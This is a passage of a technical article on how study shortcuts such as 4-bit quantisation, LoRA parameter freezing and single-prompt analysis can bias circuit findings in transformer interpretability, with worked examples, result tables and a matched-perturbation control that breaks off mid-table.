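# Confounds in mechanistic interpretability: quantisation, frozen parameters and single-prompt analysis

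## What a circuit claim says, and how a study's set-up can bias it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. They typically name a small set of internal parts and claim that these produce a particular behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name. They hope to use such results to edit, steer and monitor models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

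To save compute and time, researchers may load a model with its weights rounded to 4 bits, train only some of its parameters, or study one prompt closely instead of a large sample. Any of these choices can change which parts of the network appear to matter.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total which every later part of the network reads from and adds to. Each layer adds to it twice. Attention heads move information between token positions, and then an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out normalisation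 steps,

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more probable it is as the next token.

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can change one term and see how the logits change. A component is any part of the network that can be changed in this way: a head, an MLP block, a single neuron or an edge. An edge is the connection that carries one part's output into another part's input. A circuit is a subset of components that someone claims produces a particular behaviour. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and 32,491 edges between its heads and MLP blocks.

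*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in that model. The task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". One way to get this right is to list the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that do roughly this. Duplicate-token heads mark that "John" has already appeared. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass that signal on to name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and copy the remaining name to the output.

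They measured the behaviour by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. All the sentences came from 15 templates, fixed sentence patterns filled in with random names, places and objects. The task is still in use, partly for convenience. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because the answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and because the template varies along controlled dimensions.

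### Patching, ablation and attribution

To find out which heads matter, researchers compare two prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is changed just enough to remove or reverse that behaviour. For IOI, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) changes the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) changes it to "Mary" instead, which makes "John" the right answer.

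Activation patching then takes three runs. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt and saves the activations, runs the clean prompt and records the logit difference, and runs the clean prompt again with one component's activation overwritten by the saved value. The effect of a set of components $S$ on input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $f$ is the model, $M$ is the metric (here the logit difference) and $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement activation. If the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 2.0 when a head is patched, that head's effect is 1.5.

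One can also patch in the other direction, copying clean activations into a corrupted run to see which ones restore the behaviour. The two directions can give different results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a component C that works only if A and B both supply the right signal. Restoring only A or only B in a corrupted run does not restore the behaviour, because the other is still corrupted, so this experiment misses both. Corrupting either one in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so that experiment finds both. If A or B alone is enough, the restoring experiment finds both and the corrupting experiment misses both. In either direction, patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so patching between two IOI sentences with the same grammar will not reveal the components that handle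 the grammar.

Ablation removes a component's contribution rather than swapping in a matched alternative. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network rely on the component's average output. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that used the same template but contained three unrelated names. This keeps the grammatical information and removes the information about which name is repeated. Ablation can still understate a component's role. When they ablated all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads, which normally do something else, took over the copying.

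Testing components one by one gets expensive. The number of runs grows with the number of prompts multiplied by the number of components, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. For every edge of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompts that comes to more than 32 million patched runs. Attribution patching replaces them with a first-order estimate. For an edge with clean activation $z$ and corrupted activation $z'$,

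$$\Delta M \approx (z' - z)^\top \, \frac{\partial M}{\partial z},$$

and two forward passes plus one backward pass give the estimate for all edges on a prompt at once.

The estimate can be poor. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared it with true patching on a small model that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$), and attribution overstated effects by about a factor of two. Even so, its rankings recovered published circuits better overall than the slower method they compared it with. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, improves the estimate by averaging the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs. It helped on most of their tasks but not on IOI. On that task, with the logit difference as the metric, circuits from both attribution methods levelled off at reproducing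 about 60% of the behaviour, while circuits from true patching quickly passed 80%.

### Faithfulness and overlap

Those percentages are faithfulness scores. To compute one, the researcher runs the clean prompt but feeds corrupted activations through every edge outside the circuit, then compares the circuit's change in output with the full model's:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}}(\text{clean}) - M(\text{corrupted})}{M_{\text{full}}(\text{clean}) - M(\text{corrupted})}.$$

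Suppose the full model's logit difference rises by 4.0 from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, and the circuit's rises by 3.2. Faithfulness is then 3.2 / 4.0 = 0.8. The score can exceed 1, for example when the circuit leaves out heads that reduce the logit difference. It is also unstable when the full model's rise is small. If that rise is 0.2, an error of 0.1 in the circuit's rise changes the score by 0.5.

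Scores from different papers are comparable only if they were computed the same way. Wang and colleagues report that their circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance, but they replaced activations outside the circuit with their averages and did not subtract a corrupted baseline. A high score also doesn't show that a circuit is complete. A simpler version of their circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that lower the right answer's logit, reproduced the full model's logit difference about as well as the larger circuit did.

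To ask whether two analyses found the same circuit, researchers usually compute the Jaccard index of the two sets of components:

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}.$$

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an index of 50 / 150, or about 0.33, even though half of each circuit's edges are shared. The baseline depends on whether one counts components or edges. Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for quite different tasks had an index of at least 0.25 for heads and MLP blocks, but often only 0.05 to 0.15 for edges. They also warn against reading a moderate index as evidence of a shared mechanism. Their circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had an index of 0.58, but the category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task.

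### What a confound is

The IOI study found that in GPT-2 small, on sentences from 15 templates, 26 heads reproduce most of the logit difference when average activations replace everything else. Researchers chose the model, the templates, the metric and the replacement activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) concludes that a circuit depends on both the model and the pipeline used to estimate it.

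A confound is a feature of a study's set-up that could have produced or altered the result, and whose effect the design does not separate from the proposed explanation. Zhang and Nanda found one when comparing two ways of corrupting IOI prompts. When they added random noise to the repeated name, patching made head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10) appear to harm the model's performance, although earlier evidence suggested that it helps by detecting the duplicate name. The harmful effect did not appear when they replaced the name instead. The head's attention pattern showed that the noise had largely wiped out its usual response, which is plausible because a first-layer head receives the noised tokens directly. A study that used only noise could not have distinguished the model's normal behaviour from an effect of the noise.

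Each of the three shortcuts raises a different question. With 4-bit weights, the question is which model the study measured. Researchers accept the rounding to save memory. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes for its weights at 16 bits each and little more than 4 at 4 bits, which can decide whether it fits on the available graphics card. 4-bit quantisation stores each weight as one of 16 codes plus a scale shared by a group of weights, so every weight matrix $W$ becomes $W + E$, where $E$ is the rounding error. The result is a network with slightly different weights, and researchers have to measure how much its behaviour differs. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) reports that some builds shift a model's behaviour while others at the same bit width do not. A circuit found in the rounded model may well exist at full precision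 too, but researchers have to check.

Fine-tuning studies have a separate problem, which is that the training method can limit how the weights change. Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory, so researchers often freeze most of them. The usual method is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, $B$ and $A$, so a layer computes $y = Wx + BAx$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in $W$. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that $B$ typically starts at zero, so the added product changes nothing at first, and that the product can be merged into $W$ after training. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reports 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a threefold cut in memory.

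*LoTR* (2024) reports that the original LoRA experiments put adapters on the attention matrices. A researcher who copies that choice freezes the MLP blocks, so fine-tuning can only change the attention weights. A finding that only attention changed would be accurate, but it would not be evidence that the model would still learn the task there if the MLP weights were also trainable.

The choice of prompt can bias a single-prompt study. Researchers use one prompt to save labour more than computing. When Zhang and Nanda patched heads one at a time with name replacement and the logit difference, they detected only one of the three name-mover heads. They concluded that a full account of the circuit also needs extensive manual inspection and patching along individual paths, which nobody can do by hand for thousands of prompts. For one prompt and one corruption, a researcher can compute a component's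 effect without sampling error. But a claim about a task concerns the average effect over all the prompts that count as the task, and one prompt may be far from that average. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, note that early single-sample work offered little insight into how models handle a task as a whole. *PatchLens* (2026), in its account of patching for non-experts, mentions that research practice has mostly moved to sweeps over many prompt pairs, though methods that trace one prompt in detail remain popular.

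### False findings and findings stated too broadly

One of the two kinds of damage a confound can do is to produce a false finding. Head 0.10 appeared to harm performance on the task, but it helps, and the measurement had the wrong sign. Only a changed set-up could expose this error, because the same noise would have disturbed the head on every additional prompt.

Other findings are true in the cases the researcher measured but wrong or untested in others. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results don't show how a model behaves outside the prompts used. Wang and colleagues tested their own result on longer passages. In one, John and Mary go to a store, a second sentence adds that "Mary had a good day", and John then hands over a bottle of milk, so that both names now occur twice. GPT-2 small rated the wrong name more likely 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the ordinary sentences.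 When the middle sentence was about John instead of Mary, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added length did not explain the errors. On the harder passages the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern which their analysis did not cover. The 26-head account still holds for the original templates, but it would be too broad as a general account of how the model finds indirect objects.

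This kind of overreach is sometimes harmless. Researchers who patch a head and measure an effect of 0.5 tend to reuse that number when they describe the rest of the circuit, as if it would hold whatever the other heads did. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time generally cannot test this assumption. They tested it in the IOI circuit by changing an S-inhibition head and measuring whether a name-mover head's effect stayed the same when its output was held fixed. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, so the reused number was nearly right. They repeated the test on 24 new prompts with two preregistered criteria for the size of the change, and all 8 templates met both. They call the result exploratory, and it covers only one connection in one small model.

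## What 4-bit quantisation changes inside a model

How closely a 4-bit model resembles the original depends on the measurement. In one small Qwen model, quantisation barely changed the overall ranking of attention heads, but 8 of the top 34 heads dropped out of the top 34.

### How the rounding works

The simplest method is round-to-nearest, with one scale $s$ for each group of typically 64 or 128 weights. Each weight $w$ gets a whole-number code $q$ between −8 and 7, and the model later computes with the restored value $\hat w$:

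$$q = \mathrm{round}(w / s), \qquad \hat w = s\,q.$$

The software picks each group's scale so that the weight with the largest absolute value gets the code 7 or −7. With one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights, storage takes 4.125 bits per weight. Each restored weight is within half the scale of the original.

If a group's weights are 0.70, −0.31, 0.12 and 0.04, the largest is 0.70, so the scale is 0.1. The codes are 7, −3, 1 and 0, and the restored weights are 0.70, −0.30, 0.10 and 0. If the group also contains a weight of 2.8, the scale rises to 0.4. The first four codes become 2, −1, 0 and 0, and the restored weights are 0.80, −0.40, 0 and 0. The larger scale has rounded 0.12 to 0 as well as 0.04. If the four inputs are all 1, the original four weights add 0.55 to the output. They add 0.50 after the first rounding and 0.40 after the second.

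NF4, short for 4-bit NormalFloat, uses 16 unevenly spaced levels instead of even steps. Trained weights are approximately normally distributed, as Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Audio Models Efficiently*, mention when they explain the format, so most weights lie close to zero. NF4 has more levels there. Measured as a fraction of the group's largest weight, neighbouring levels are less than 0.1 apart around zero and about 0.3 apart at the two ends. For the same four weights, the two formats give these restored values:

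| Original weight | Even steps | Even steps, with 2.8 in the group | NF4 | NF4, with 2.8 in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.25 |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

NF4 keeps the smallest weight from rounding to zero in the group without an outlier. It still distorts the weights when the group includes the outlier, nearly doubling the weight of 0.12.

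Two other common methods choose the rounded values more carefully. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error so far, using sample texts to estimate which errors matter. AWQ finds the weight channels that multiply the largest activations and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision.

NF4 stores weights in 4 bits, but Agarwal and colleagues note that the arithmetic need not be 4-bit. The software converts each block of weights back to a 16-bit format just before multiplying. Activations stay in 16 bits throughout, so a researcher can patch and ablate them as usual. The user chooses the 16-bit format separately from the weight format. The two common options are fp16, which has finer steps, and bf16, which covers a wider range.

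The rounding error is also fixed once the model has loaded, so adding prompts does not average it away.

### From a rounding error to a different list of heads

In an attention head, the rounding error affects both the queries and the keys, whose products are the attention scores $z_i$. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

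If rounding raises one token's score by $\delta$ and leaves the other scores alone, that token's odds, $a_i/(1-a_i)$, grow by a factor of $e^{\delta}$. With $\delta = 0.2$, a token that had 60% of the head's attention now gets about 65%, and a token that had 99% gets 99.2%. The same error therefore affects a head that divides its attention much more than one that already attends almost entirely to one token. Later layers receive the changed output and add their own errors.

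Cut-offs can make a small change look large. Suppose a researcher scores 336 heads and keeps the top 34, and rounding swaps the heads in places 34 and 35. The Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of two lists and equals 1 when the order is identical, is still 0.9999997. But the two top-34 lists share only 33 of the 35 heads that appear in either, a Jaccard index of 0.94. Many methods for finding circuits end with a similar cut-off, keeping only the components or edges with the largest estimated effects.

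### A ranking that survives and a list that does not

Many heads put much of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. A common explanation is that attention weights must add up to one, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant. Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift*, asked whether the heads that are the strongest sinks at full precision are still the strongest after NF4 quantisation.

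The experiment ran three small models on 500 web texts of about 4,096 tokens each. A head's score was the average attention that later positions gave to the first token. The experiment ranked all heads by this score in bf16 and again in NF4, then compared the full rankings and the top 10%.

| Model | Rank correlation, all heads | Jaccard index, top 10% | Top heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.980 | 0.619 | 26 of 34 |
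| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.990 | 0.789 | 30 of 34 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.983 | 0.793 | 46 of 52 |

The last column follows from the Jaccard index. If two lists of $k$ heads share $m$, then $J = m/(2k - m)$, and the share of heads kept is

$$\frac{m}{k} = \frac{2J}{1+J}.$$

An index of 0.619 means that 76.5% of the heads stayed on the list. Two lists drawn at random would have an index of about 0.053 and share about 10% of their heads. The overlap in all three models is far higher than that.

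The choice of texts does not explain the lost heads. When Chen and colleagues made separate 4-bit lists from two halves of the 500 texts, the indices for the three models were 0.943, 1.000 and 0.962, so the two lists differed by one head at most. Switching from bf16 to NF4 replaced eight, four and six heads. Comparing precisions on one text at a time gave average indices between 0.63 and 0.77, so averaging over many texts did not bring the lists much closer together. Agreement was lower on longer texts in Qwen2.5-0.5B but higher in the other two models, so text length made no consistent difference either.

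The overall rank correlation also hides changes within single layers. In layer 22 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the second-to-last, the heads' order before quantisation had a correlation of only 0.033 with their order afterwards, so the old order was almost no help in predicting the new one. The overall figure stayed high because some layers have much stronger sinks than others, and those differences survived. If a layer's 14 heads held neighbouring places in the overall ranking, reversing their order would lower the overall correlation by only about 0.0001.

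A ranking can also change harmlessly when the scores are nearly equal. Near-ties are probably not the whole explanation for layer 22, because the division of first-token attention among its heads also shifted, by 6.2 times the average across the model's layers. They could explain layer 26 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the rank correlation fell to 0.587 but the shift was below average. No layer of Llama-3.2-1B had such a low correlation, and its lowest was 0.929.

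Chen and colleagues leave the large shifts in the last Qwen layers unexplained. The range of weight values in a layer did not predict the shift in any of the three models, although the outlier example makes a wide range an obvious explanation. The last layers also did not account for the lost heads. When the researchers inserted the 4-bit scores for layers 22 and 23 into Qwen2.5-0.5B's full-precision ranking, the top 34 heads did not change.

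To put the effect of precision in proportion, they compared it with a change of corpus. They repeated the measurement on 75 examples from LongBench, a benchmark of questions about long documents. Converted from Jaccard indices into heads, the results are:

| Model | Kept when only precision changed | Kept when only the corpus changed | Kept when both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27 of 34 | 24 of 34 | 21 of 34 |
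| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 of 34 | 18 of 34 | 18 of 34 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44 of 52 | 47 of 52 | 46 of 52 |

In both Qwen models, the corpus mattered more than the precision. In the 1.5B model, moving from web text to LongBench replaced 16 heads, while moving from bf16 to NF4 replaced two. In Llama, precision mattered more, with eight heads replaced by the change of precision and five by the change of corpus. A researcher who checks precision but tests on only one kind of text may therefore miss the larger effect.

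The full-precision runs computed in bf16 and the NF4 runs in fp16, so, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison "does not isolate weight rounding alone". The two 16-bit formats differ far less from each other than 4-bit weights differ from 16-bit ones, so rounding probably caused most of the lost heads. But heads near a cut-off can swap places after a very small disturbance, and it is unclear from these data how many did so because of the compute format. Running the unquantised weights in fp16 as well would have shown how many. The study also measures where heads attend but does not test whether the heads that changed places matter for any task.

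### Neuron counts and written explanations

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, studied neurons instead of heads. They examined the MLP neurons in the first, middle and last layers of several models, with 4-bit (NF4), 8-bit and 16-bit weights. They scored each neuron's contribution to answers on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, using integrated gradients, the gradient averaging that EAP-IG also relies on. A neuron counted as salient if its score on at least one question exceeded 80% of the highest score in its layer.

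| Model | Salient neurons, 4-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1,104 | 1,154 | 966 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,942 | 5,100 | 4,693 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,393 | 1,279 | 1,280 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,765 | 3,878 | 4,111 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,113 | 1,479 | 1,487 |

Singh and Sajjad suggest that small models rely on fewer neurons at full precision than after quantisation, and that larger models do the opposite. Five models are weak evidence for this pattern, and Llama-2-7B doesn't fit it. In Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-3B, the 8-bit neuron count is further from the 16-bit count than the 4-bit count is, although 8-bit rounding is much finer. The counting method may be part of the reason, because the threshold depends on the highest score in a layer, and more neurons pass if that score falls. Almost all of Mistral's drop at 4 bits came from the first layer, where the count fell from 513 to 142.

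The main limitation for claims about circuits is that these results give only the number of salient neurons, not which neurons they are. Llama-2-7B had 1,280 salient neurons at 16 bits and 1,279 at 8 bits, but the two sets could share nearly all their members or none.

Singh and Sajjad also counted dead neurons, whose activation stays at or near zero on every input. Quantisation hardly changed their number. Going from 16 bits to 4 bits changed the share in the first layer from 23.35% to 23.43% in OPT-6.7B and from 21.51% to 21.46% in Phi-2. In the other models the share never exceeded 0.05%. Rounding small weights to zero evidently does not deactivate whole neurons, which makes sense because each neuron adds up thousands of weighted inputs.

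Of the two models tested, Phi-2 had fewer pairs of neurons with strongly correlated activations at 4 bits than at 16 bits (781,583 compared with 907,352), while Llama-2-7B had more (23,315 compared with 21,644).

In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found mainly that the effects of quantisation vary in direction. They quantised four Qwen2.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, with GPTQ, AWQ and the bitsandbytes library, and tested the effect on several things people use to understand models. Some were texts the model writes itself, such as explanations of its answers and counterfactuals, which are small edits to an input meant to change the model's answer. Others concerned how the model recalls and combines facts.

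Simple factual recall mostly got slightly worse with 4-bit quantisation. On 9,696 questions, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 60.1% with GPTQ, and the 72B model's from 78.3% to 76.8%. But two 4-bit builds of the same model can differ greatly. The 14B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 25.2% with GPTQ, but only to 70.3% with bitsandbytes.

On questions that require two facts in a row, 4-bit GPTQ lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 20.6% to 19.6% and raised the 72B model's from 9.2% to 11.1%. The bitsandbytes results on this test deserve less weight because the 4-bit and 8-bit versions of three of the four models have identical scores to two decimal places, which is unlikely when the two versions are rounded differently.

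Forty-eight participants rated explanations and counterfactuals on a five-point scale, and their ratings varied too. Trust in the 7B model's counterfactuals fell from 3.90 at full precision to 2.69 with AWQ. Trust in the 32B model's explanations fell from 3.41 to 2.55 with AWQ but rose to 3.51 with 8-bit GPTQ. These ratings concern the text a model produces, and a model's explanations can get worse without any change in how it computes its answers.

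One part of the study measured how much each neuron in the 7B model raised the log-probability of the correct answer. These contributions shrank after quantisation, most of all in the last two layers, and this held for every quantisation method the study tried. The analysis covered four kinds of fact, chosen because accuracy on them had dropped noticeably, so the same neurons may change much less on facts that the model still gets right.

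### The same causal measurements in bf16 and NF4

Attention patterns and neuron counts are indirect evidence about a circuit. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) reports the same causal measurements on five models in both bf16 and NF4.

The behaviour is the influence of a model's first answer on its second. Armstrong asks the model a yes/no question such as "Is chess a sport?", fixes its answer to Yes or No, and then asks a second question about chess. The coupling is the change in the log-odds of a second Yes when the first answer is Yes instead of No. Positive coupling means that a first Yes makes a second Yes more likely.

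Armstrong then looked for the cause in the residual stream. Each question's direction is the difference between the stream after Yes and after No. Two of the measures are the percentage of question pairs with positive coupling and the correlation between coupling and the similarity of the two questions' directions. Two others are the share of the coupling that returns after patching in the direction at a single layer and the share that returns after patching the ten highest-ranked attention heads.

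| Model | Positive pairs, bf16 → NF4 | Correlation | Patch at one layer | Ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.9% → 8.4% | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.62 → 0.78 | 0.61 → 0.64 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.1% → 35.1% | 0.77 → 0.74 | 0.32 → 0.40 | 0.59 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20.2% → 19.6% | 0.74 → 0.75 | 0.69 → 0.65 | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.0% → 45.5% | 0.83 → 0.84 | 0.13 → 0.14 | 0.41 → 0.40 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 47.1% → 46.7% | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.25 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.50 |

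In Qwen2.5-14B, NF4 quantisation nearly halves the percentage of positive pairs, whereas it varied by about one point or less across three separate sets of test items. That measure has a cut-off at zero, so a small change can switch the sign of pairs with a coupling close to zero. The patching result has no such cut-off, and it also moved, from 0.62 to 0.78, with a spread of 0.02. In NF4, more of the first answer's influence was still at the answer token at the tested layer, and less had passed to later tokens.

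Qwen3-14B's percentage of positive pairs changed somewhat. The change in its patching result is within the variation between test sets, which was 0.16 in bf16. The three larger models barely changed on any measure, but five models are too few to establish that larger models are less affected by quantisation.

Armstrong's summary of the check reports that the correlation differed by at most 0.09 between precisions, and the coupling left after ablating the shared direction by at most 0.03. Both figures are correct, but the summary omits the two measures that changed most in Qwen2.5-14B. Results at two precisions can match closely on whether a direction matters but differ on how often it pushes answers one way or the other.

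The check also helps in judging another of Armstrong's results. Across 22 models, the ten highest-ranked heads carried all of the coupling in the smallest instruction-tuned models, 41% to 79% of it in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and only 28% and 40% in the two largest, at about 70 billion. Armstrong concludes that the circuit spreads over more heads as models grow. But Armstrong ran the two largest models only in NF4 and most of the others in bf16, so size and precision changed together, and quantisation could in principle have caused the drop.

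Quantisation probably did not cause the fall in the ten-head share. In the five models run in both bf16 and NF4, the share differed by at most 0.05, and in four of them it was higher in NF4, whereas quantisation would have to lower it to explain the fall. The fall also appears among the bf16 models alone. However, the comparison does not show whether the same ten heads carry the share at both precisions.

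### Degradation at 4 bits, collapse at 2

Quantisation can also damage a model so badly that no recognisable version of the original mechanism remains. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared 4-bit and 2-bit GPTQ on factual recall, with prompts such as "The capital of [X] is". They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B and checked the results on three other models.

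Even 4-bit rounding made the models get some facts wrong that they had got right at full precision. Llama-3.1-8B got 2,116 of its 7,777 wrong (27%), and the other three models got about 12% wrong each. But the correct answer usually stayed among the model's top few candidates. At 2 bits, accuracy fell to zero, the correct answer typically ranked in the thousands, and the model tended to produce common words such as "the".

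To find out what had gone wrong with the lost facts, the researchers first copied residual-stream activations from the full-precision model into the quantised one. At 4 bits, doing this in early layers at the last token of the subject (the last piece of the country's name, say) substantially raised the probability of the correct answer, so the rest of the network could still use accurate activations. At 2 bits, the same patch had no effect.

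They also set activations to zero, one layer and token position at a time, and mapped how much the probability of the correct answer fell. The 4-bit map resembled the full-precision map, with the largest effects at the same token and in the same layers, but the effects were weaker. This is partly unavoidable, because on facts that the 4-bit model gets wrong, the probability of the correct answer starts lower and can fall less. The problem is worse at 2 bits, where the correct answer has almost no probability to begin with. The 2-bit map was faint and without structure, but it would be faint whatever the mechanism, so it does not show on its own that the mechanism has gone.

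Other evidence supports the collapse more directly. Zhou and colleagues compared the 1% most active MLP neurons in the quantised and full-precision models. The overlap remained high at 4 bits but was small at 2 bits, with a Jaccard index of about 0.1. More than 30% of the inputs to the MLP's gates, which switch neurons on or off, changed sign at 2 bits. When they quantised only the first two of Llama's 32 layers to 2 bits, accuracy on the facts that had survived 4-bit quantisation dropped from 100% to 42%.

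At 4 bits the damage was much easier to repair. Keeping just the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B at 8 bits brought back 68% of the lost facts. With only the query and key matrices at 4 bits, the model still got 90% of these facts right, compared with 54% with only the value matrices at 4 bits and 38% with only the MLP weights. So for factual recall in this model, errors in where heads attend did less harm than errors in the content that heads and MLP blocks pass on, even though softmax can amplify rounding errors.

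These findings are fairly reassuring for interpretability work on 4-bit models, with two limits. They come from short factual prompts in a fixed format, and Zhou and colleagues leave complex reasoning for later work. Zhou and colleagues also stress that the number of bits does not strictly determine which of the two kinds of failure occurs. The 14B model that fell to 25% accuracy with 4-bit GPTQ may be a 4-bit build with more serious damage, though nobody has examined it in this way.

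### Findings without a full-precision counterpart

The ablation maps from the factual-recall study are the closest of these results to a comparison of circuits. They show which layers and token positions matter, but don't identify individual heads or the edges between them. None of the studies cited here compares discovered circuits, sparse-autoencoder features or attribution graphs at both precisions. Sparse-autoencoder features are patterns that a second network learns to pick out of a model's activations, and attribution graphs trace how such features influence one another and the output on a given prompt.

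Some findings exist only at 4 bits. In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 70B to make 1,000 numbered observations of its own processing, and tested whether the words it used corresponded to anything measurable in its activations. In 50 runs, the number of words such as "loop" and "recursive" correlated with how similar the size of the layer 5 activations was from one token to the next ($r = 0.44$). The correlation was 0.05 in 25 runs in which the model described external subjects such as roller coasters and knitting. Dadfar concludes that the correspondence is specific to self-examination.

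The Llama experiments used NF4 with double quantisation, which compresses the scales as well as the weights. The self-examination and description runs used the same rounded weights, so rounding explains the difference between them only if it affects the two tasks differently, which is possible. When Dadfar added a steering vector to the activations in another condition, the model got stuck repeating itself in 9 of 50 runs. Repetitive text could plausibly raise both the count of "loop" words and the similarity of successive activations. If the quantised model repeats itself more than the original, the correlation between the two might be weaker at full precision.

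The difference between the two correlations is also less certain than it looks. With 50 and 25 runs, a standard test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.10. Dadfar found a similar kind of correspondence in Qwen2.5-32B, with other words and other activation measures, so a quirk of one quantised model is a less likely explanation. But that finding does not show that the "loop" result holds in the original Llama. Repeating the 50 unsteered runs in bf16 would test this, though the weights would take up about 140 gigabytes instead of about 35.

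## Controls that separate quantisation effects from noise

Suppose a researcher runs a model in bf16 and in 4-bit and finds that a certain head matters only in bf16. Something about the 4-bit format may have disabled that head. But rounding also changes nearly every weight slightly, and another disturbance of the same size might also have made the head appear unimportant. In that case, the result is weak evidence about quantisation and mainly shows that the finding that the head matters was fragile.

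### Random errors of the same size

The matched-perturbation control disturbs the full-precision weights as much as rounding does, but in a different pattern. The researcher quantises a weight matrix $W$, converts it back to 16 bits and subtracts the original, which gives the rounding error $E$. The size of the error is its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The researcher then draws a matrix of random numbers $R$, scales it to the same norm and adds it to the original weights:

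$$W_{\text{control}} = W + \frac{\lVert E \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert}\, R.$$

The last step is to repeat the measurement on the original model, the 4-bit model and several such controls. If the controls change the result as much as the 4-bit model does, and in the same direction, the rounding pattern is not needed to explain the change. These controls leave the trained model nearly intact, unlike randomising the weights, which tests whether a method finds circuits where there are none. The controls are full-size 16-bit models, so they need the memory that quantisation was meant to save.

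There are two useful variants. Shuffling the rounding error keeps exactly the same error values but assigns them to different weights. Reversing its sign gives a mirror image. For the four weights from the earlier rounding example, all four disturbed versions below are equally far from the original:

| Version | Weights |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.70, −0.31, 0.12, 0.04 |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 0.70, −0.30, 0.10, 0 |
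| Random error | 0.73, −0.33, 0.14, 0.06 |
| Shuffled error | 0.66, −0.31, 0.13, 0.02 |
| Reversed error | 0.70, −0.32, 0.14, 0.08 |

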